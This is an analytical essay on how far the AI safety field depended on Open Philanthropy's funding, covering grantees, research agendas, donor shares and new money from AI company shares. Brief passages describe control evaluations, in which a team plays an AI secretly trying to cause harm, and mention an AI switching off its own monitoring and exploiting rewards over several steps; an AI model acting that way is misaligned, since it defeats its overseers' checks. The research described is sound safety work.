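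People could also move to other employers. When Habryka wrote that hardly any of the field's founders could still get Open Philanthropy's support, one early safety researcher answered that many of them didn't need it because they now worked for AI companies or governments. One of his examples was Geoffrey Irving, who has since left the British government to lead Resolution with funding from Coefficient Giving. Habryka replied that AI companies' incentives were even worse than Open Philanthropy's. A company salary can replace a researcher's grant, but the company may not want the same research.

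### Who survived, and on whose money

MIRI kept its budget close to its previous level, Lightcone came within $57,000 of the point where it expected to close, and Rethink Priorities kept some of the affected projects. The difference seems to depend less on the quality of their work than on the resources each had when the funding stopped. MIRI had years of reserves and a wealthy supporter who had been giving since at least 2017. Lightcone had a large audience but little in the bank. The work at Rethink Priorities depended on whether a foundation cared about the same animals.

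The donors who filled the gaps also overlap. The SFF matched donations to both MIRI and Lightcone, and Tallinn is also the largest backer of Lightcone Commons. The SFF gave about $35 million to all its grantees in 2025, and it could afford $1.6 million for MIRI because most safety groups got their money elsewhere. If Open Philanthropy had dropped twenty groups of MIRI's size at once, replacing 60 percent of their budgets would have cost about $88 million a year. The survival of a few groups shows that Open Philanthropy could leave some grantees without forcing them to close, but it doesn't show that the same donors could have replaced its funding everywhere.

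These donors are also hard to call fully independent of the work Open Philanthropy funded. Habryka argues that groups such as MIRI, LessWrong and the Future of Humanity Institute helped persuade Tallinn and Buterin to give to AI safety, and that Open Philanthropy had at times supported those groups to great effect. Moskovitz doubted that the other donors' involvement owed much to Open Philanthropy. The groups may have helped persuade these donors even if Open Philanthropy's funding contributed little, since MIRI and LessWrong were attracting supporters before Open Philanthropy funded them.

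### Projects that never began

All the groups in this comparison either existed before they lost Open Philanthropy's money or operated without it, so they had names, staff and people who would notice if they closed. A proposal that Open Philanthropy turned down in 2019, from two researchers with no organization, may have left only an email behind if the researchers took other jobs.

This makes replacement funding look more common than it is. Suppose a funder turns away ten established groups and ten proposals for new ones. Eight of the established groups find other donors, and one of the new ones gets started. Someone who looks five years later will find nine groups still at work and may remember the two that closed, which gives a success rate of nine out of eleven, or 82 percent. The true rate is nine out of twenty, or 45 percent, once the nine forgotten proposals that never got started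 are included.

New groups are also worse at finding replacement funders, because they lack the reserves, past donors and readers that helped MIRI and Lightcone. They need most of their money before they have anything to show for it, and their founders can't wait long without a salary. A funder's refusal can therefore do the most damage to new groups, though it leaves little evidence in those cases.

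Public complaints give a distorted picture too. Habryka could describe Lightcone's losses in detail because he had a large audience and had already lost the money. A founder who hopes to apply again next year has a reason to keep quiet. One critic of the funder's policy work said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged some people from talking to officials about AI risk because it thought them too inexperienced. Those people may never have applied for funding. The critic conceded that some of this gatekeeping could have prevented harm, but without names or details, outsiders can't tell which cases did.

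Some missing projects would have failed, and a funder that refuses those helps the field. Others may have appeared later under different founders, though with the shared grant system the same founder tried again. Lightspeed Grants is unusual because Habryka stayed in the field, kept his organization open and could explain afterward what he had stopped building. Had he not done so, Lightcone Commons would have looked like a new idea in 2026, and nobody outside Open Philanthropy would have had reason to ask why it hadn't started sooner.

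## Research agendas the money built, spread or left to others

A research agenda can depend on Open Philanthropy more, or less, than the groups that pursue it. The UK AI Security Institute now works on Redwood's methods for controlling untrusted AI systems, so that research would probably continue if Redwood closed. MIRI, by contrast, kept operating after it gave up the research it was known for.

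Three facts help show how much a research agenda depends on a funder: who had the idea, who first paid people to work on it, and who does the work now. An agenda depends most on a funder that prompted the idea, was the only one to pay for the work, and still supports most of the people doing it. If the idea had already been in print for years, the funder may only have spread it. If governments or companies have since taken up the agenda, it no longer needs the funder, though it might never have reached them without the early grants.

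Open Philanthropy funded work on the first two agendas in the table. The other three now rely mostly on other donors.

| Agenda | Who had the idea | Who first paid for it | Who does it now, and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing AI through its chips | Academics and AI researchers | Unclear, but Open Philanthropy was an early donor | Think tanks, universities and engineers, with money from donors and governments |
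| Proving AI-written code correct | Computer scientists, decades ago | Universities and governments | Startups and researchers, partly with investors' money |
| Mathematical theory of agents | Mainly MIRI's researchers | MIRI's private donors | Individuals and small groups, with small grants |
| Welfare of AI systems | Philosophers | Universities | Academics, nonprofits and AI companies, with money from specialized donors and the companies |
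| Campaigns to slow or halt AI | Researchers and activists worried about extinction | Mostly private donors | MIRI and other campaigners, with money from SFF, Moskovitz and the public |

### Governing AI through its chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are much easier to find and count than software. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use the chips to check whether developers follow rules. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) already had a section on how secure hardware could help developers prove claims about their work.

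At Harvard, Shavit worked out a fuller design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save part of the model in its memory as a kind of fingerprint, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings used in training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the recorded training produces those fingerprints. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

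The sample could be fairly small. If a company used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden training run, and each of them kept a trace, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the design can't detect small training runs, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Shavit presented the design as a list of problems to solve before anyone could build such a system.

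Shavit names no funder, but thanks twenty people for comments, including Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy. So the funder had some connection to the people discussing the idea, but there is no sign that Open Philanthropy came up with it. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its work on AI governance, included security features on advanced chips in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* and added that none of the ideas were original to him. He came close to active grantmaking by inviting people with useful skills, contacts or money to tell him which ones they wanted to develop.

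Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities $154,801 for research on AI governance, focused on these hardware features. It also supported work on chip mechanisms at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) turned the idea into a proposal for American officials. A protected module on each chip would check that its software was up to date and that it had a valid license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew. A chip smuggled abroad would stop working when its license ran out.

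CNAS found that many chips already had much of the necessary technology, which phone makers use to block unauthorized apps. But commercial versions usually don't have to withstand an expert with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the mechanisms secure enough, and suggested that the government reward those companies with better access to export markets.

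Other researchers and funders have since joined this work. Engineers from six universities worked with researchers from RAND and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, on *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the CNAS report, went on to work on a related design for ARIA, a British government research agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how a separate processor on each chip could help countries verify agreements about AI. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* had proposed making the design open source so that rival governments could inspect it.

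Coefficient Giving argues that policy groups benefit from donors who suit their political setting, such as European donors for European policy. Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a chip mechanism that only American donors had paid to develop. British money doesn't remove this problem, but it makes the research less dependent on one country and one funder.

By late 2026 a simpler version of the idea had reached Congress. The Chip Security Act would require a way to tell whether exported AI chips had gone somewhere they shouldn't. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do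 it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a chip's owner might have time to hide the evidence before the inspectors arrive.

Open Philanthropy probably brought this agenda to policymakers sooner and in more detail, but it didn't create the agenda. Worries about chips being smuggled to China would have led officials to consider tracking them anyway.

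RAND's work is harder to trace because its funding came with few conditions. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, now runs RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a $5.5 million gift for him to spend at his discretion, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million. Matheny divided the larger gift among a policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a research fund and a center for research on China. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024), he put a further $6 million into that center, which works on technology and security.

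These three gifts total $22 million, less than 5 percent of the $469.7 million in revenue that RAND's *How We're Funded* lists for 2025, and RAND would exist without them. But government agencies commission most of its research, and in 2023 few of them were asking how a foreign intelligence service might steal an AI model's weights. RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* in May 2024, and Coefficient Giving counts this kind of work among the results of its support. AI companies would have tried to protect their models anyway, because a stolen model is a commercial loss, but they had less reason to publish an analysis that outsiders could use to judge their defenses.

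### Proving that AI-written code is correct

To verify a program formally, someone writes an exact description of what it must do and then proves mathematically that it always does so, whereas ordinary testing covers only some of the possible inputs. Writing the description is often the hard part. If the description of a sorting program requires only that the result be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The description must also include the requirement that every original item appear in the result.

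Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since the 1960s. The proofs took experts so long to write that engineers mostly saved them for cases where a mistake would be disastrous. AI could make them much faster to write, and it makes them more useful, because models write more code than people can carefully check.

Open Philanthropy didn't originate this agenda, which would be doing well without its funding. The funder may have mattered more to Theorem, which it supported as a research nonprofit before Theorem became a startup with investment from Y Combinator. Investors might have funded Theorem from the beginning, or they might have become interested only because the nonprofit had shown that its methods could work. Howell found a similar effect among energy firms, where a first government grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital. It would help to know whether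 Theorem's founders had approached investors before they took the grant, and how those investors responded.

The change in who pays may also affect the research. A bank might buy proof that its payment software handles every case correctly, but not need proof that an AI system can't switch off its own monitoring. Theorem could then grow quickly while spending a smaller share of its time on the problem that interested its first donor.

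### A slow start on technical research

Open Philanthropy was late to expand its support for technical safety research. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put the 2024 total at roughly $50 million and called that pace "too slow." He said this was mainly because the funder had struggled to hire qualified senior staff and had been disappointed by its earlier technical grants, even as better AI models were making new grants more promising.

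A shortage of staff can't be the whole explanation. According to *New roles on my team*, all three people who had led or mainly worked on these grants left in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the large grants and Asya Bergal the small ones. Yet the funder gave considerably more to technical safety in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, when more of its staff worked on the area.

Because the total was low, individual choices also had a large effect. The technical team spent about $25 million in 2024 on better tests of what AI agents can do, around half of what the funder committed to technical research that year. The rest covered all other technical work, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and new training methods. No one on the staff was clearly responsible for the security of AI models, although the funder had recognized its importance early. A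 security expert who wanted to enter the field in 2023 might therefore have found no one at the field's largest donor whose job was to respond.

### How the 2025 call steered researchers

To catch up, Open Philanthropy announced *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of research, and had more available if the proposals were good. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing time to a new organization. Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could expect a reply within two weeks.

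Open Philanthropy starred eight of the 21 areas, the ones it was especially eager to fund, and marked three with a dagger to warn that it would be hard to persuade to fund them. It advised people with several ideas to avoid the daggered areas and preferably choose a starred one. It also acknowledged that the list leaned toward subjects its evaluators knew and wasn't meant as an objective ranking of importance.

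Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) set conditions for each research area that influenced how people would work as well as what they would work on. For instance, someone who wanted to make a model forget dangerous knowledge had to test the method against an attacker with full access to the model's weights. A theorist had to check that real neural networks didn't routinely violate the theory's claims. These standards are sensible, but they rule out some research before anyone has judged the idea behind it.

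Some agendas already existed, and the call was mainly a way to spread them. One of the starred areas was control evaluations, in which one team plays an AI system that is secretly trying to cause harm and another team tries to get useful work out of it safely. Redwood had developed this approach with a handful of people, and the call let researchers at any university apply for money to extend it.

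In the discussion of *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, one researcher was sad to see so little about how to make a system aligned in the first place. Most of the listed directions were about finding problems or understanding models. The researcher wanted more work on training AI systems through debate and on MONA, a method that rewards each step according to an overseer's judgment of where that step will lead. A system trained this way gains nothing from a trick that benefits it only several steps later.

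Another commenter doubted that donors needed to pay for this, since AI companies would adopt such methods anyway if they made models more useful and would probably ignore them otherwise. The first researcher replied that the methods take a lot of practice to work well, so a company that first tried one after a problem appeared would get poor results. The researcher also conceded that much of the work suits companies better, because it requires near-frontier models and a lot of computing power. The two agreed that some promising work on debate was missing from the list.

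The funder's interests had been different four years earlier. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* lists only four directions, one of which was better ways of using human feedback, a subject that includes debate. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million over two years. The funder's interests had changed again by 2026, when Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, whose leader is known for his work on debate. An agenda missing from one call could therefore regain favor later, but a doctoral student choosing a subject in spring 2025 couldn't have known that.

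### The mathematical theory of agents

In this field, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. Textbook theories of choice usually treat the agent as separate from the world, like a player looking at a chessboard. An AI system is part of the world it reasons about, so it can't hold a complete model of everything, including itself. It may also have to decide whether to trust a more intelligent successor whose decisions it can't predict. MIRI wanted to find general solutions to such problems before anyone built a system powerful enough for the answers to matter.

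MIRI had donors long before Open Philanthropy's first grant. It chose to scale back its theoretical work while Open Philanthropy was still its main funder, so lack of money was not the reason.

Open Philanthropy may still have made it harder for others to continue the work. In 2025 it put research on the nature of agency under one of the daggers, commenting that the subject had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability." It also admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from poor ones. It may continue to lack that expertise, because a funder that supports few agent theorists has little reason to hire someone who can judge their work.

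The people still working on the agenda are mostly individuals and small groups, whose most likely supporters are SFF and funds that make small grants. Some of the agenda's aims have carried over to better-funded theoretical work. Resolution's mathematicians, like MIRI's, want guarantees that hold in untested situations, but Resolution's start from how real neural networks learn. The funder was willing to back that approach on a large scale.

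### The welfare of AI systems

If an AI system could suffer, how people trained and used it would matter morally. Researchers study which features of a system would be evidence of experience, and whether its own statements would be evidence too, given that it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Philosophers employed by universities were asking such questions long before Open Philanthropy existed.

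When Good Ventures stopped funding work on AI welfare in 2024, specialized donors took over part of the funding. Longview Philanthropy runs a Digital Minds Fund. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, prioritizes AI welfare, preventing misuse and helping advanced AI systems cooperate. It gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026, though only some of this goes to welfare. AI companies have also begun to fund the work, and Anthropic has its own research program on the welfare of its models.

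The agenda has therefore probably grown since Good Ventures left, even though Rethink Priorities struggled to find long-term support for its part. The new funders don't fully replace Good Ventures, however. A company's researchers can examine unreleased models, which an outside philosopher can't, but their employer could lose money if they concluded that its products deserved protection. Good Ventures has been willing to consider grants in this area again since October 2025, which could help fund research independent of the companies.

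### Campaigns to slow or halt AI

The Future of Life Institute brought this idea to a wide audience in March 2023 with an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. MIRI now wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence.

Muehlhauser himself favored fairly strict rules. He wanted developers to need a license for the most advanced models and for large groups of chips, and a way to shut down those chips quickly in an emergency. But he didn't propose a general halt, and he was less certain about the danger than MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in a recent *Time* op-ed for shutting down the development of more powerful AI. These were Muehlhauser's personal opinions, though he was in charge of the funder's AI policy grants.

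Other donors had fewer doubts. Jaan Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, committees with the power to veto it, and off-switches. SFF is large enough to support several small campaigns, and it matched donations to MIRI. This money funded the agenda's growth. In early 2026, Moskovitz, one of the two people behind Good Ventures, gave to MIRI and became a major supporter of work that his grantmakers had mostly left to others.

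Open Philanthropy may also have helped these campaigns by accident. A treaty to halt the training of larger models would be hard to enforce if nobody could tell what was running in a rival's data center. Shavit mentions outright bans among the rules that chip inspections could enforce. If the mechanisms work, they will make a halt more practical, whether or not their donors support one.

### Do researchers study what the donor likes?

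Researchers in a field with one large donor have a reason to choose questions the donor likes, and Open Philanthropy partly wanted this. It wrote in its 2025 call that many researchers had switched to safety and done valuable work, and it hoped to attract more. After an earlier call, it funded tests of hacking ability by three university teams, and it seems unlikely that all three would have built one at the same time without the offer of money. But Stanford's team must have done much of its work before the award, and hacking was a natural subject for anyone worried about AI in 2024.

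A donor can also change what a field studies without changing anyone's mind. If it funds people who already work on control and turns down people who work on agent theory, the control researchers will hire students and the agent theorists may leave. Some applicants may change only their vocabulary, describing the project they already meant to do in terms of the donor's concerns. Open Philanthropy gave applicants a motive to do this when it warned them that it might ask how their proposals connected to its reasons for the call for proposals.

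Counting papers before and after the call would not be enough to separate these effects from ordinary scientific fashion. Suppose starred topics rise from 20 to 50 percent of papers by academics who depend on outside grants, and from 20 to 40 percent of papers by researchers at AI companies, who don't need the money. Then something other than the call probably explains about two-thirds of the academics' increase. Even this comparison could mislead, because company researchers read the academics' papers and may take up the same topics.

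Researchers can also influence the funder. Open Philanthropy drew up its list with technical advisers, and it starred control after Redwood had already shown that the approach was useful. Rapid growth in a topic would be weak evidence that the funder steered research if it began before the call, and better evidence if it began only after the topic was starred. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers abandoned a topic when the funder lost interest and returned to it when the funder became interested again.

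The type of grant also matters. Matheny could spend RAND's gifts on almost anything, so RAND's staff had more reason to consider his preferences than the funder's. Applicants to the 2025 call, by contrast, had to meet a detailed list of requirements. If the funder's preferences guide people, those on restricted grants should move toward its favorite topics more than similar people with general support.

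Open Philanthropy's own files may hold the best evidence. It let people submit several short summaries for the 2025 call, so it could ask those applicants which idea they would have pursued with unrestricted money and compare that with the idea it invited them to develop.

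## How much of the whole field depended on one funder

The boldest claim about Open Philanthropy is that most of today's AI safety field depended on its choices. The claim follows if three things are true:

1. Open Philanthropy supplied most of the philanthropic money for AI safety.
2. Other donors would not have replaced that money.
3. The people it paid for would not have done similar work at AI companies, universities or government institutes.

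The evidence gets weaker further down the list.

### Its share of the donations

The table adds up rough public estimates for eleven funders from the summer of 2026. The staff column counts people who work on AI safety grants.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
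| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million | 8 |
| Total | $554 million | $1.78 billion | 109 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% | 64% |

The estimates count some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact and BlueDot makes its own grants. This double counting is small and matters less than the missing donors. The estimates leave out the Future of Life Institute, which once received a donation worth $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, and several foundations that support METR. If such donors gave another $100 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share was 61 percent.

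The funder's own total for 2025 is lower, at $351 million, probably because it covers only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The $400 million comes from grants published under two of the funder's programs, one of which deals with global catastrophic risks in general, so it may include policy grants and some work outside AI. It also leaves out any grants the funder hasn't published. Using the lower total hardly changes the funder's share, which comes to about 70 percent.

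The 2026 column involves more guesswork. Longview's figure assumes that Longview will move as much money in the second half of the year as in the first, and some of that money goes to causes other than AI. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants, and the rest of its figure is extrapolated. If neither gave anything more that year, Coefficient Giving's share would be 67 percent.

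One estimate is hard to reconcile with the others. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that climate philanthropy, at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy had been in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. The $168 million that Open Philanthropy committed to technical work, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 would be 22 to 37 percent of that total. Policy grants would raise the share, and "about 20 times" is imprecise, but other donors may have given more than the published estimates suggest.

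Benjamin Todd, who helped recommend grants for the SFF, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Good Ventures supplied more than half of the philanthropic money, and wrote that grantees often got 80 percent of their funding from it. Open Philanthropy probably supplied most of the money, though perhaps by a smaller margin than 72 percent suggests.

The couple behind Good Ventures supplied about four-fifths of the money Coefficient Giving directed across all causes in 2025. If the same was true in AI safety, they supplied about 58 percent of the field's funding. Coefficient Giving's advisers also influenced where the other donors' money went, and the amount it directed from such donors more than doubled that year.

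Very few people exercised that judgment. In November 2025, the funder's technical safety team had three grant investigators, who had evaluated more than $140 million in grants that year. A different person in one of those jobs could have changed where tens of millions of dollars went.

### Would other donors have replaced the money?

If the funder had given nothing in 2025, the other ten funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much to keep the total the same. On the 2026 estimates, they would still have to give 2.3 times as much.

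Todd saw another funder, the SFF, react after Good Ventures left several areas in 2024. The SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in the round he worked on but gave over $19 million, which still left gaps. He guessed that the groups Good Ventures wouldn't fund could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money and had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did.

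Todd was encouraging people to donate, and he included groups that Open Philanthropy had turned down on merit and that other donors may also have doubted. He expected new donors to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, and the 2026 estimates suggest that much more money arrived. The other funders expect to give about five times as much in 2026 as in 2025. But 86 percent of the increase comes from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation gave nothing to AI safety before 2026, so its money came too late for a group that lost its grant in 2024.

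Open Philanthropy may itself have affected how much other donors gave. It advised more than 20 people who were giving significant amounts to AI safety, and it sometimes matched other donors' gifts dollar for dollar. Limits that grantees set on its share of their funding could also encourage other donors to give. Suppose a group wants at most half its money from Good Ventures and has raised $1 million from it and $1 million elsewhere. If a new donor gives $1 million, Good Ventures can add a second million, and the group's budget doubles from $2 million to $4 million. This gives the new donor a strong reason to give, but it also means that the second million from Good Ventures depended on that donor, so it would be a mistake to credit it to Good Ventures alone.

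This group would also survive without Good Ventures, but at half its size. Todd says many organizations got 80 percent of their money from one donor. Without that donor, such an organization would have to replace four dollars for every dollar it had raised elsewhere.

A large donor can also lead others to stay away because they assume it will pay for anything good. There is some evidence that other donors did stay away from AI safety. Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that it could typically recommend outside donors AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures made. If other donors had been searching the field thoroughly, they would probably have already found many of these grants. But Open Philanthropy was recruiting donors when it made this claim, and the claim doesn't show why they were absent, since most wealthy people had never considered giving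 to AI safety.

Open Philanthropy probably attracted more money from other donors than it displaced. Jaan Tallinn may be an exception. The SFF, which he funds, increased its AI safety giving sharply in 2023, after FTX collapsed, so he seems to have had more to give when the field needed it. Without Open Philanthropy, he might have funded several of the best-known groups, but he could not have come close to replacing it across the whole field.

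Many policy groups need donors who suit their political setting. Todd estimated that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organization. These groups had to find other donors even if Good Ventures was willing to fund them, so they depended on it less.

### Safety researchers who don't live on donations

The largest AI companies employ many of the people who work on safety, but counts vary widely. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the count from Olson's (2026) *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

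A 2025 estimate put the technical safety field at about 620 people, including 85 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Replacing those 85 with Olson's figure would raise the companies' share of the field from 14 percent to 41 percent. The two counts differ partly because they define safety work differently. A team that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice does safety work, but it isn't the kind Open Philanthropy mainly funds, and the companies would have needed such a team even without Open Philanthropy.

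Governments employ fewer people. The same 2025 estimates include about 135 at the British, European and American bodies that work on AI safety. Outside researchers could also find public money for alignment work in 2025, which they could not in 2018. The UK AI Security Institute pays them through its Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million and had grown to £27 million when it announced its first 60 awards. The project's backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The project's funding is separate from what the British government spends on the institute's own staff and tests.

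University research gives the best reason to doubt that the field depended on one funder. The three leading machine learning conferences accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and mid-2026, according to a count in which a language model sorted papers by title and abstract. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent to 8.3 percent over that period. About 120 of the safety papers, or about 5 percent, credit Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgments. The next most credited philanthropic donor, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

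The growth also came mostly from researchers with no known link to a safety organization or donor. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Some links are missing because authors don't always name the program that trained them or the donor behind a grant. But Open Philanthropy could have supported the majority of these papers only if most of the links were missing.

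Without Open Philanthropy, universities would probably have produced a similar amount of research on the popular subjects and much less on the unusual ones. The largest group, 657 papers, studies what happens inside models, and another 298 study how models can resist deliberate attacks. Many academics find these subjects interesting and useful even if they don't worry about catastrophe. Only nine papers are about control, the research Redwood is best known for, and two are about the welfare of AI systems, but the count leaves out reports and blog posts, where researchers publish much of that work.

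It is hard to know how many people at companies and government institutes came through programs Open Philanthropy supported. MATS and BlueDot both have alumni there, but figures on where alumni work don't show what share of a company's safety team they make up.

Even an exact count of people who took part in funded programs would overstate the programs' effect. Suppose 100 of Olson's 373 people had taken part in one. Organizers of the 2022 alignment course thought about 20 of the 105 students who entered the field afterward had not already been planning to. At that rate, about 19 of the 100 would not have entered the field without the programs. Without them, the other 81 might have arrived later or known less, and the companies would have hired other people for many of the 19 jobs.

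### From a share of the money to a share of the work

A rough calculation shows how much these alternatives could matter. Suppose donors paid for work worth 100 units in 2025, and every dollar bought the same amount. The funder's 72 percent then paid for 72 units. If other donors had replaced a quarter of its money, 54 units would still have been lost. If the people left without funding had found other jobs where they did 40 percent as much good, the net loss would have been about 32 units.

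These inputs are guesses. If other donors had replaced only a tenth of the money, and people had done only a fifth as much good elsewhere, the loss would have been about 52 units. A funder that pays for nearly three-quarters of the work might be responsible for between a third and a half of its value. The funder's share of all safety work would be smaller, because the 100 units leave out what companies, governments and most universities pay for.

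However, the calculation removes Open Philanthropy for only one year and keeps everything it had already built. If Open Philanthropy had never existed, the field would have lost much more than one year's grants.

It is plausible that most independent AI safety nonprofits depended on Open Philanthropy, especially those that studied unusual problems before 2023. The same is probably not true of AI safety research as a whole, because companies and universities now do so much of it for their own reasons.

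### One large funder or two?

Some people in philanthropy argue that adding a second funder the size of Coefficient Giving would do more good than doubling the size of Coefficient Giving. With only one funder that large, a program officer's uncertain judgment can decide whether a group survives, so groups plan around what that officer will think. A scandal or a fall in one couple's fortune could hurt the whole field at once. One organization may also struggle to judge $100,000 grants to beginners and $100 million grants to large institutions equally well, because the two kinds of grants need different speeds and levels of checking.

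A second funder would also support some good projects that the first rejected. Suppose each funder mistakenly rejects 30 percent of good proposals. If their mistakes are independent, only 9 percent of good proposals will be rejected by both.

A second funder would also approve some bad projects that the first had refused. If each funder independently has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent with two funders and 65 percent with ten. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group acts alone and the consequences affect everyone. It matters in AI safety because some projects could speed up dangerous research or damage relations with officials. A few funders can reduce the problem by sharing their assessments, but doing so makes their judgments less independent.

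Supporters of a single large funder can point to its experience. Coefficient Giving's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and grantees tell them things that they wouldn't say publicly. A new funder would have to learn much of this from scratch. It would also need experienced grantmakers, who are scarce, and might hire them from Coefficient Giving. The two funders could also accidentally give large grants to the same group.

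Scale has also helped Coefficient Giving act quickly. It can commit very large sums without first assembling a group of donors, and it made most of its largest-ever grants on catastrophic risks in 2026. But size doesn't guarantee speed, since it sped up partly by removing steps from its own process. It says staff time is its main constraint. If so, doubling its money without doubling its staff would achieve less than a second team would.

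The case for a second funder is therefore good, but only if its staff and money come from somewhere else. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired its head of life sciences from Coefficient Giving. A second funder would also offer little protection if the same crash ruined both, and the donors' fortunes may rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot of money invested in AI. A commenter on a draft thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that the leading AI companies would lose most of their value or revenue within two years.

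### New money from Anthropic and OpenAI

The next large donors will probably owe their wealth to the companies that safety groups worry about. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) tied a possible $40 billion a year in giving to two stock market listings. Anthropic listed its shares that November.

*Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways the company's money could reach charities. The company has put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares, which the company matches at up to three to one. The seven co-founders have promised most of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

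The first two sources were together worth about $144 billion. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety in one year, it would exceed what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field in 2026.

The money may take a long time to arrive. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for making grants, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put shares into donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out anything in any given year. The founders must wait up to a year, and the company's filing describes their promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what they intend. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes.

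Nobody knows how much will go to safety, either. Anthropic's early gifts included $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and $200 million for research on AI and jobs. Critics also expect its shareholders to prefer technical research to campaigns against the AI industry. Some shareholders may fund such campaigns anyway, but a group that wants to halt Anthropic's work can hardly rely on their support. METR won't accept gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, so it will still need other donors. If the new money paid for other organizations, Coefficient Giving could have more left to spend on groups like these.

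These donors will make it easier to start or expand a safety group without Coefficient Giving, the funder that earlier groups needed when it was called Open Philanthropy.

Coefficient Giving may also keep much of its influence even as its share of the funding falls. It is expanding organizations now partly so that they can use the new money well when it arrives. An Anthropic employee who wants to support an established safety group in 2028 may well choose among organizations that Coefficient Giving built up in 2026.
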